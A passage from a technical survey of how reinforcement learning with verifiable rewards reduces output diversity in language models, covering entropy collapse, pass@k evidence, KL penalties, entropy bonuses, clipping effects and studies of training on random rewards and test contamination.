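| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO improved pass@64 on all three models but lowered single-attempt accuracy on the smallest by two percentage points. Correct solutions to the same problem also shared fewer equations, which suggests that the models used more varied methods. UCPO's advantage over other methods is less clear. On the larger DeepSeek model, an existing method that adds a bonus for uncertain tokens reached a pass@64 of 83.1%, almost the same as UCPO. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues report, ten points on the 2024 AIME competition, is three problems out of 30.

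Sinha and colleagues use a stronger correction, which divides each response's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. In a group with seven 29s and one 31, all correct, each 29 gets a reward of 8/7, or about 1.14, and the 31 gets 8. The group mean is 2, so each 29 has an advantage of −0.86 and the 31 has an advantage of 6. The update pushes the model back towards an even split.

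Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards if the method uses exact probabilities instead of the group's shares. Correct answers that earn 1 get equal shares, and wrong answers that earn 0 disappear. With graded rewards, training no longer maximizes the expected reward. Two responses with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would end up at 50.5% and 49.5%, so a tiny reward gap no longer makes one response nearly certain. But if one response earned 1 and a hundred others earned 0.1 each, the policy would choose the best response only about 9% of the time.

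They tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter language model on three puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. The figures are the share of these answers that the trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs that fit some observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit some data | 9.5% | 61% |

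These differences are large and are averaged over five seeds, but the result for the graphs depends heavily on the settings. Sinha and colleagues tried 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap. The best found 44% of the valid answers and the worst found 18%. Doubling the group size from the best setting reduced the figure to 26%. Still, all 15 combinations did better than GRPO.

The scaled method also found many more distinct high-scoring molecules in a drug-design task, for example 1,580 compared with 418. This is weaker evidence for the scaling, because the method replaced the whole learning rule of REINVENT, an established system. The method needs a way to tell whether two responses count as the same outcome. This is simple for molecules but harder for proofs, since two proofs of the same theorem can differ in wording, method or both.

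### Entropy collapse

For most tasks, nobody can list the correct answers, so researchers often measure variety by the entropy of the policy:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

For language models, v usually ranges over the possible next tokens, and researchers average H over the positions in a response. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06.

Entropy often falls quickly in training with verifiable rewards. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model whose entropy started at about 0.25. It dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. The fall was almost the same whether they made one update per batch or eight, so reusing old samples doesn't explain it.

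Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall with a covariance. If the logits change by small amounts Δz(v), each probability changes by π(v) times the difference between Δz(v) and its average. Substituting this into the formula for entropy gives

change in H ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, relative to those of unlikely tokens. Under a policy gradient, the change in a logit depends on the token's advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive for most of training, which accounts for the steady decline.

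The covariance is usually positive for a pretrained model, because its most likely tokens are often good ones. In the prime-number example, however, it starts out negative because the most likely answer is wrong. Training therefore raises the entropy at first, from 0.90 to 0.96 in the second row of the table, before it falls to 0.22 in the third.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a probability threshold that determines how raising a single token's logit affects the entropy H. Raising the logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. At the start of the example, the threshold is 41%, so rewarding either correct answer raises entropy. When 29 reaches 95%, the threshold is 80%, so rewarding 29 lowers entropy, while rewarding 31 still raises it.

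*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the same effect into two factors, the advantage and a quantity that depends only on the token and its context. Reversing the sign of the advantage reverses the effect on entropy, so penalising a very common token raises entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of entropy collapse. This agrees with the earlier finding that training only on failures preserves more ways to solve a problem than training only on successes.

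### Whether models trade entropy for performance

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula that links entropy H to performance R on test problems:

R = −a e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and e^H is the effective number of options, which is 2 for two equally likely tokens and 1 when the model is certain. The formula implies that performance rises as the number of options falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model improves by reducing its entropy and stops improving once none is left.

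According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the fit covers 11 models and three training methods, all without a KL penalty. In the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

The formula describes training runs in which nobody tried to control entropy. Jin and colleagues tested whether performance can rise without a lasting fall in entropy by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an initial drop, entropy returned to about that level and stayed there. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and eventually passed that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy had collapsed. This is direct evidence that better performance doesn't always require lower entropy, although it comes from one model.

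The correlation between entropy and performance across checkpoints also varied by task. It was −0.89 for average accuracy on a programming test, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and ranged from about −0.15 to +0.42 on the mathematics tests.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a formula of the same form, but only as an approximation that requires a perfect final reward and a particular learning-rate schedule. The fitted formula is therefore better read as a description of ordinary runs than as a law about what training can achieve.

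### Removed errors and lost answers

Entropy can fall because a model stops making mistakes or because it drops correct answers. Suppose a model gives 29, 31 and 27 with equal probability. The table compares two ways training could change these probabilities.

| | Start | Error removed | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 29 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of 31 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
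| Probability of 27 (wrong) | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Part from success or failure | 0.64 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Part from variety among correct answers | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0 |

Total entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, even though in one the model always answers correctly and still gives both primes, while in the other it no longer gives one of the primes and is wrong more often than before.

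Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, derive the split in the last two rows. If p is the probability of success, the entropy over complete responses is exactly

H = H(success or failure) + p × H(correct responses) + (1 − p) × H(wrong responses)

The last term is zero in the example because there is only one wrong answer. Yu and colleagues further divide the variety among correct responses into differences of method and differences of wording within a method. A model that settles on one wording for each method loses entropy but keeps all its methods. The average token entropy that developers usually record during training combines all of these.

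Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five variants of it. In all 12 final models, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones, even among responses to the same question. Some of the entropy removed by training therefore probably came from wrong responses. One method reduced entropy to nearly zero within the first quarter of training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems, about the same as GRPO.

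They also grouped valid solutions by method and calculated how much of the original variety each model kept. GRPO kept 94% of the effective number of solution methods in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one. Across all training methods with reported figures, the range was 84% to 99.9%. Every trained model lost some variety, but far less than in the experiment with 20 outputs, where variety collapsed almost completely. The study used one seed and one pass through the data, and longer training could remove more variety.

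In the same study, the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of 13% in the size of the change. This confirms the approximation is accurate, but a covariance over all responses can't show whether the lost entropy came from errors or from correct methods.

### Evidence from many attempts

Pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, is a more practical measure of what the model can still do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training changes a model's success rate from 50% to 95% on one problem and from 2% to 0.1% on another. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because attempts at the second problem now almost never succeed.

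Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the share that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before training than after. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images. The original models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they already had, but had not given them new ones.

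A model with hundreds of attempts may guess a numerical answer without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had answered correctly. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On competition problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guesswork is also unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests. These checks make lucky guessing an unlikely explanation, though they cover few problems.

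Another objection is that a user with 128 different answers still has to find the right one. Unless something can check the answers automatically, a model that is right more often on its first attempt may be more useful. Yue and colleagues accept this and use pass@k only to measure which problems a model can solve given enough attempts.

The conclusion that training can't extend that reach is more doubtful, because it depends on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. Qu and colleagues' experiments with partial solutions also suggest this, since their model learned to solve problems it had failed 128 times in a row.

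Newer measurements confirm that pass@k often falls, but not always. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng et al., 2026) trained three models on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and tested them on other problems. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model did worse than the original with both 16 and 32 attempts. The paper also trained the models with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's parameters, measure the reward of each altered copy and move the model towards the changes that scored best. This raised average performance with 1, 16 and 32 attempts. Both methods used the same kind of reward, so the result suggests that the drop comes from how GRPO updates the policy. But evolution strategies also produced smaller gains than GRPO on a single attempt, so they may have preserved more variety partly because the models learned less.

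In Yu and colleagues' experiments, four of the six smaller trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model when given 64 attempts, and two solved fewer. At the larger size, the original model solved 94.8% of the problems, one trained model equalled this, and the rest solved fewer. Models that had kept more solution methods tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but there were only five or six models of each size to compare.

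A fall in pass@k is only indirect evidence that a model has lost variety among its correct answers. If a model switches from giving both 29 and 31 to giving only 29, its pass@k on that prompt stays the same, because 29 is still correct. Pass@k falls only when the model becomes less likely to answer some problem correctly. This could happen if it drops a method that was unnecessary on most problems but essential on a few. Interference between unrelated problems, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed as the cause, would have the same effect. To distinguish these two causes, researchers would need to check whether the problems the model can no longer solve are the ones that required the methods it stopped using.

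## What entropy bonuses and KL penalties can prevent

Expected reward is the same whether a model keeps several correct answers or only one. Developers who want to keep more of them often add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, or a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Either term changes the result of training, and a coefficient, β, controls by how much.

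### Where a KL penalty stops the policy

Write π₀(a) for the reference model's probability of response a. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

J_β = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best policy turns out to be

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(a) = β log( π\*(a)/π₀(a) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the objective leaves

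J_β = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the single best policy.

The ratio between two responses A and B, with a reward gap of d, is then

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp(d/β)

At the penalised optimum, the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(d/β). The table shows the effect on two responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

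| β | Odds multiplied by (gap 0.1) | Better response (gap 0.1) | Better response (gap 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | almost exactly 100% | 99.995% |

With a penalty, the size of the gap affects the destination as well as the speed. The equation for the log-odds x becomes

dx/dt = 2p(1 − p)( d − β(x − x₀) )

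where x₀ is the log-odds under the reference model. Growth stops when x reaches x₀ + d/β. In the cat-name example, where the gap is 0.01, a β of 0.1 stops "Milo" at about 52%.

Training may end before a weak penalty balances the reward. At a β of 0.001, the probability of "Milo" would stop rising at 99.995%, but ordinary REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 54,000 updates to reach even 99%. In a shorter run, the probability stops rising because training ends.

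GRPO can also undo most of the KL penalty's protection. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small reward gaps but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. In groups of two, a gap of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a gap of 1 would without the division. If nothing else affects the scores, a β of 0.1 then lets the probability of "Milo" rise to 99.995% instead of stopping it at 52%.

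The same β has different effects on different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates the β at which 90% of the optimal policy's responses would pass an automatic check. This β is 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's responses pass and 0.45 if half of them do.

### Whether a penalised policy can collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the optimal policy itself concentrates on one kind of answer. Better training would then make the loss of variety worse. They consider three cases:

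- If two answers are equally likely under the reference model but earn different rewards, the optimum multiplies their odds by exp(d/β). They describe a β of 0.001 as common, which turns a gap of 0.1 into odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1.
- If two answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A rare correct answer stays rare.
- If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one of their examples, an answer worth 1.0 is about a seventh as likely under the reference model as an answer worth 0.75. The better answer becomes the more likely one only when β is below 0.13.

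*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy under the penalty does too, and infers that the model can't collapse.

Both results are correct because they use different standards. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability, while the other proof only requires each probability to be above zero. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, a worse answer that started out as likely as the better one ends up with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A user would need about 15,000 responses for an even chance of seeing it at least once, so for most purposes it has disappeared.

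The argument about collapse is weaker when rewards are equal. If the reference model answers 29 three times as often as 31, the KL-penalised optimum keeps that ratio, so the model still gives both answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, treat this as an advantage of penalised reinforcement learning. In their test problem, which had 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO covered both regions at every β above zero. They also tested a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model sees one correct response and then guides the model's other responses. This method collapsed onto a single region at every β, because the copy favours responses similar to the one it has seen.

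Training can lose more variety than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The optimum would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the objective did not require this collapse. The popularity effect and sampling drift are more likely causes.

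GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. It adds β times the logarithm of how many times rarer an answer is than the most likely good answer in the batch. If 31 is a third as likely as 29 and β is 0.01, the bonus for 31 is only 0.011. With this change, many runs on the same task produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of response, compared with 4.0 under GRPO. A separate measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

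### Why dropping an answer costs so little

The KL penalty above, called the reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. If the policy stops giving an answer, that answer's term in the sum shrinks to zero, and the penalty comes only from the extra probability that the remaining answers receive. The forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero.

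Suppose the reference model answers the prime-number question with 29 (30% of the time), 31 (10%) or the wrong answer 27 (60%). The table compares three policies at a β of 0.02.

| Policy | Average reward | Reverse KL | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 and 31 in the original ratio, no errors | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.982 |
| Always 29 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.976 |
| 29 and 31 in the original ratio, 1% errors | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.973 |

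Never answering 31 lowers the objective by only 0.006, less than being wrong 1% of the time would. If a model can't use both primes as answers without making occasional mistakes, it scores higher by always answering 29.

Dymetman shows that, as β shrinks, the optimum approaches the policy in the first row, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A language model may be unable to represent that policy exactly, but it can easily memorise one correct response. Training with a small β would then favour a model that gives a few correct responses very reliably.

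Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating one symbol.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated base models, using exact gradients. At a β of 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, but their entropy was only 0.23, compared with about 2.0 for the target in the main example. Their average distance from the target was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the same kind of policy could have come as close as 0.36.

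These base models cover only 27 sequences and are not language models. The memory restriction also deliberately makes the target unreachable. Even without this restriction, policies that started from the base model collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy trained with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome depends on the training path as well as on what the model can represent.

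Covering more answers can also reduce accuracy. When Dymetman minimised the forward KL from the target, the policies kept more of the valid sequences, but only 43% of their outputs were valid.

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one is a different change. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum as

π(a) = β π₀(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When rewards are equal, this also preserves the reference ratios, so it does nothing for rare correct answers. With unequal rewards it is much milder. For a gap of 0.01 and a β of 0.001, the worse of two initially equal answers keeps a probability of about 5%, compared with 0.005% under the reverse KL.

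In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it until just before its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems began to fall, then continued with a penalty for moving away from that best version. Penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. They report that DeepSeek used 0.001 for its reasoning model R1.

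Raising β reduced the reverse KL much more than the forward KL. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was dropping solutions that its best version had used. The measurements fit this explanation but don't show that losing those solutions caused accuracy to fall. Stronger evidence is that accuracy stopped falling when they added one correct response from the best version to each training group.

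### A slight human preference for typical text

A reward model rarely gives two equally good answers exactly the same score. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preference data contain a typicality bias, meaning that annotators tend to favour familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as

r = true quality + α × log π₀(response)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the penalised optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, for example, a response that was three times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes nine times as likely.

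*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the bias from 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that annotators had rated equally correct. The response that was more likely under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be put directly into the formula for whole responses.

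They can still show how much the optimum magnifies a slight preference. Suppose two equally good responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, so each token in the more typical one is about 10% more likely. With an α of 0.57, the reward gap is 0.057, and under the standard model of human comparisons annotators would choose the more typical response 51.4% of the time. If the reward model learns this preference exactly, the optimum multiplies the odds of the typical response, which was already more likely, by 1.8 at a β of 0.1, by 17 at 0.02 and by about 300 at 0.01.

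The size of the bias is uncertain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or detail, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. Part of the estimated bias could therefore be a preference for better writing.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking a trained model for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, which suggests that training suppresses some variety without removing it. The stated probabilities may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

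### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every option the same probability. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to exp(r(a)/β), and a reward gap has the same effect on the odds as before. Unlike a KL penalty toward a pretrained language model, an entropy bonus does not keep the policy near sensible text.

This makes the coefficient hard to choose. Suppose one next token earns a reward of 1 and 100,000 others earn 0. At a β of 0.05, the optimal policy picks the good token 99.98% of the time. At 0.1, that falls to 18%, because the many bad tokens together outweigh the good one.

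Xu and colleagues compared an entropy bonus with other methods on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Accuracy is averaged over six problem sets, and pass@32 is measured on the 2024 AIME.

| Method | Accuracy | pass@32 | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% | collapsed |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% | collapsed |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% | grew out of control after about 400 steps |
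| Higher upper clipping limit | 49.8% | 57.7% | oscillated |
| Token-level balancing | 52.4% | 62.4% | stable |

The entropy bonus improved accuracy over GRPO with eight updates, but lowered pass@32 by almost ten points, or about three of the 30 AIME problems. The added randomness therefore did not give the model more ways to solve problems. Responses also became much longer as entropy rose.

A bonus that switches off when entropy is high enough can avoid this runaway growth, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

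### Asymmetric clipping

The 2025 method DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, raises the clip's upper limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%. A successful token with a probability of 1% can then rise to 1.28% instead of 1.2%.

Xu and colleagues found that tokens clipped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit would mostly have reduced it. Relaxing only the upper limit therefore lets through more of the updates that preserve variety.

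Clipping does nothing on the first update from a batch, so raising the clipping limit can't help developers who make only one update per batch. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, making only one update also gave better results than either the higher limit or the entropy bonus, even though entropy collapsed. Entropy remedies may therefore help partly by offsetting the harm of reusing old samples. However, the single-update runs also used a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates.

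### Adjusting individual tokens

Xu and colleagues' method estimates how much each token's update raises or lowers entropy, then rescales the updates so that the two effects cancel. If the updates that lower entropy have a total effect of 3 and those that raise it have a total of 1, the method halves the first group and multiplies the second by 1.5, so both total 1.5.

This added 2.3 points of accuracy and 1.1 points of pass@32 over ordinary GRPO at one update per batch. The adjustments averaged only about 0.1%. A fixed adjustment of that size gave 49.8% accuracy, no better than ordinary GRPO, so any benefit must come from varying the adjustment between batches.

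Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *STARE* why small adjustments could be enough. In a long response, the effects that raise and lower entropy nearly cancel, so a slight change in their weights can reverse the net effect. Without a correction, a fall in entropy leads to further falls, because the model samples fewer rare tokens and so has fewer successful ones to push entropy back up.

Luo and colleagues' method gives extra weight to the rarest tokens in successful responses. One version also reduces the penalty on the rarest tokens in failed responses. Both adjustments switch off when entropy reaches a target, because permanent reweighting could make entropy grow out of control. They report stable training for more than 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models, and 4% to 8% higher average accuracy than DAPO and other methods on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

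Developers still have to choose the target, and token entropy is an imperfect guide to the variety they want. A rare token in a successful response may begin a different solution method or may just be an unusual word, and the reweighting treats both the same way. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that token entropy did not track either the number of different strategies a model used or how many more problems it solved with extra attempts.

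## What training on random rewards amplifies

If a model's rewards come from coin tosses, every response has the same expected reward. Any systematic change must then come from the update rule, the starting model or the way researchers measure the result, so random rewards are a useful test of the theory.

### What the theory predicts

When the reward doesn't depend on the action, the average REINFORCE update is the product of two averages:

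average of (r − b) ∇ log π(a) = (average of r − b) × (average of ∇ log π(a)) = 0

The second factor is always zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. A common response receives more above-average rewards than a rare one, but also more below-average ones, and their effects cancel on average. This also holds for GRPO as long as clipping has no effect.

In a single run, random sampling makes the logits drift, and nothing returns them to their starting values. Over many runs, the average change in each logit should be close to zero.

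Random rewards can still change a token's average probability. Suppose a model picks one of two tokens 95% of the time, and a random update moves the log-odds up or down by 1 with equal chance. The probability becomes either 98.1% or 87.5%, which average to 92.8%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that small random updates raise the average entropy of a two-action policy if the more likely action has a probability above 82.4%, and lower it otherwise.

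Language models are usually more certain than that about the next token. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. Random rewards should therefore make such a model slightly less certain on average. Chen and colleagues did see entropy rise when they trained a model on random rewards without clipping.

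### Large gains on one family of models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They compared several rewards by testing the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| Responses that earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
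|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

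GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so when most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised ones are too. The gain therefore can't come from many of the rewarded responses being correct.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved when each response had only a 0.1% chance of a reward, but it did not change when there were no rewards at all. At a 0.1% chance, about 98% of groups of 16 responses contain no reward and produce no update. When one response in a group does get a reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.87, so rare random rewards still cause large updates.

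### More reasoning in code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Training on random rewards raised this share to 95.6%. The model solved 61% of problems when it used code and 28% when it didn't.

If both success rates had stayed the same, the extra code would have raised accuracy to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems.

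A test without any training gives better evidence that code helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

With correct rewards, code use rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Random rewards can't cause such a correction, because they don't depend on which method works.

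### Whether clipping favours existing habits

Shao and colleagues suggested clipping as a possible cause in the first version of their paper, and they present it as the explanation in their 2026 revision. As an example, they apply GRPO's usual clipping limits, 20% above or below a token's probability when it was sampled, to a token that starts at 85% and one that starts at 2%.

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
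|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 102%, which is impossible to reach |
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Random rewards push a token up and down equally often, so any bias comes from the pushes that clipping blocks. Above the upper limit, clipping blocks only upward pushes, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, it blocks only downward pushes, so the average push is upward. The common token can never reach its upper limit, so clipping can only bias it upward. The rare token can reach both limits, and the upper one is slightly closer (0.19 away in log-odds, compared with 0.23 for the lower limit).

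This bias requires several updates per batch, and Shao and colleagues made eight. When they disabled clipping, code use did not rise in the same way and accuracy did not reliably improve, but some of these runs also made only an eighth as many updates. When they removed clipping from the objective directly, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar settings and found almost the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping, and conclude that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal.

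The calculation is weaker evidence than the repeated runs because it compares the sizes of the two terms, not their averages. Under random rewards, the unclipped term averages to zero, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The total effect of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of updates, so even a correction a seventeenth of the size would match the unclipped term's effect after about 300 updates. The real correction's direction varies, so the calculation doesn't show how much it matters.

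Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping on entropy more carefully by copying a model after one update and changing only the clipping rule for the next. Upper clipping lowered entropy, and lower clipping raised it less. This test used correct rewards, but longer runs with random rewards gave the same pattern. With both limits at 20%, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

Clipping therefore favours what a model already tends to do, even when rewards contain no information. But this effect doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, since Llama and OLMo also became more certain without improving in the same way.

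### Whether the model had seen the test

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest word for word and how often they still gave the correct answer.

| Model and test | Completed the question exactly | Gave the correct answer |
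|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B on MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a newer test | 0% | 2.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen many MATH-500 questions. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that random rewards help the model recall answers it has memorised.

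However, the new problems were long calculations with fractions and powers, while MATH-500 problems also require working out what to calculate. A method that helps on one may not help on the other, even without contamination.

Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template, a standard wrapper around each question, greatly lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model said to reason better after reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the model's score substantially.

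### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues argue that a model's strength matters more than contamination. Suppose n responses in a group of G are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards give them zero on average, so n(G − n)/G is also the average advantage lost by using random rewards. In a group of 16, this is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

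This helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. The average push towards correct answers is zero no matter how many responses are correct. The loss is also 1.75 when only two of the 16 responses are correct, so a weak model can have a small loss too.

The experiments support the claim better than the formula does. A Llama model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When trained on harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely improved, but a 32-billion-parameter model improved steadily early in training.

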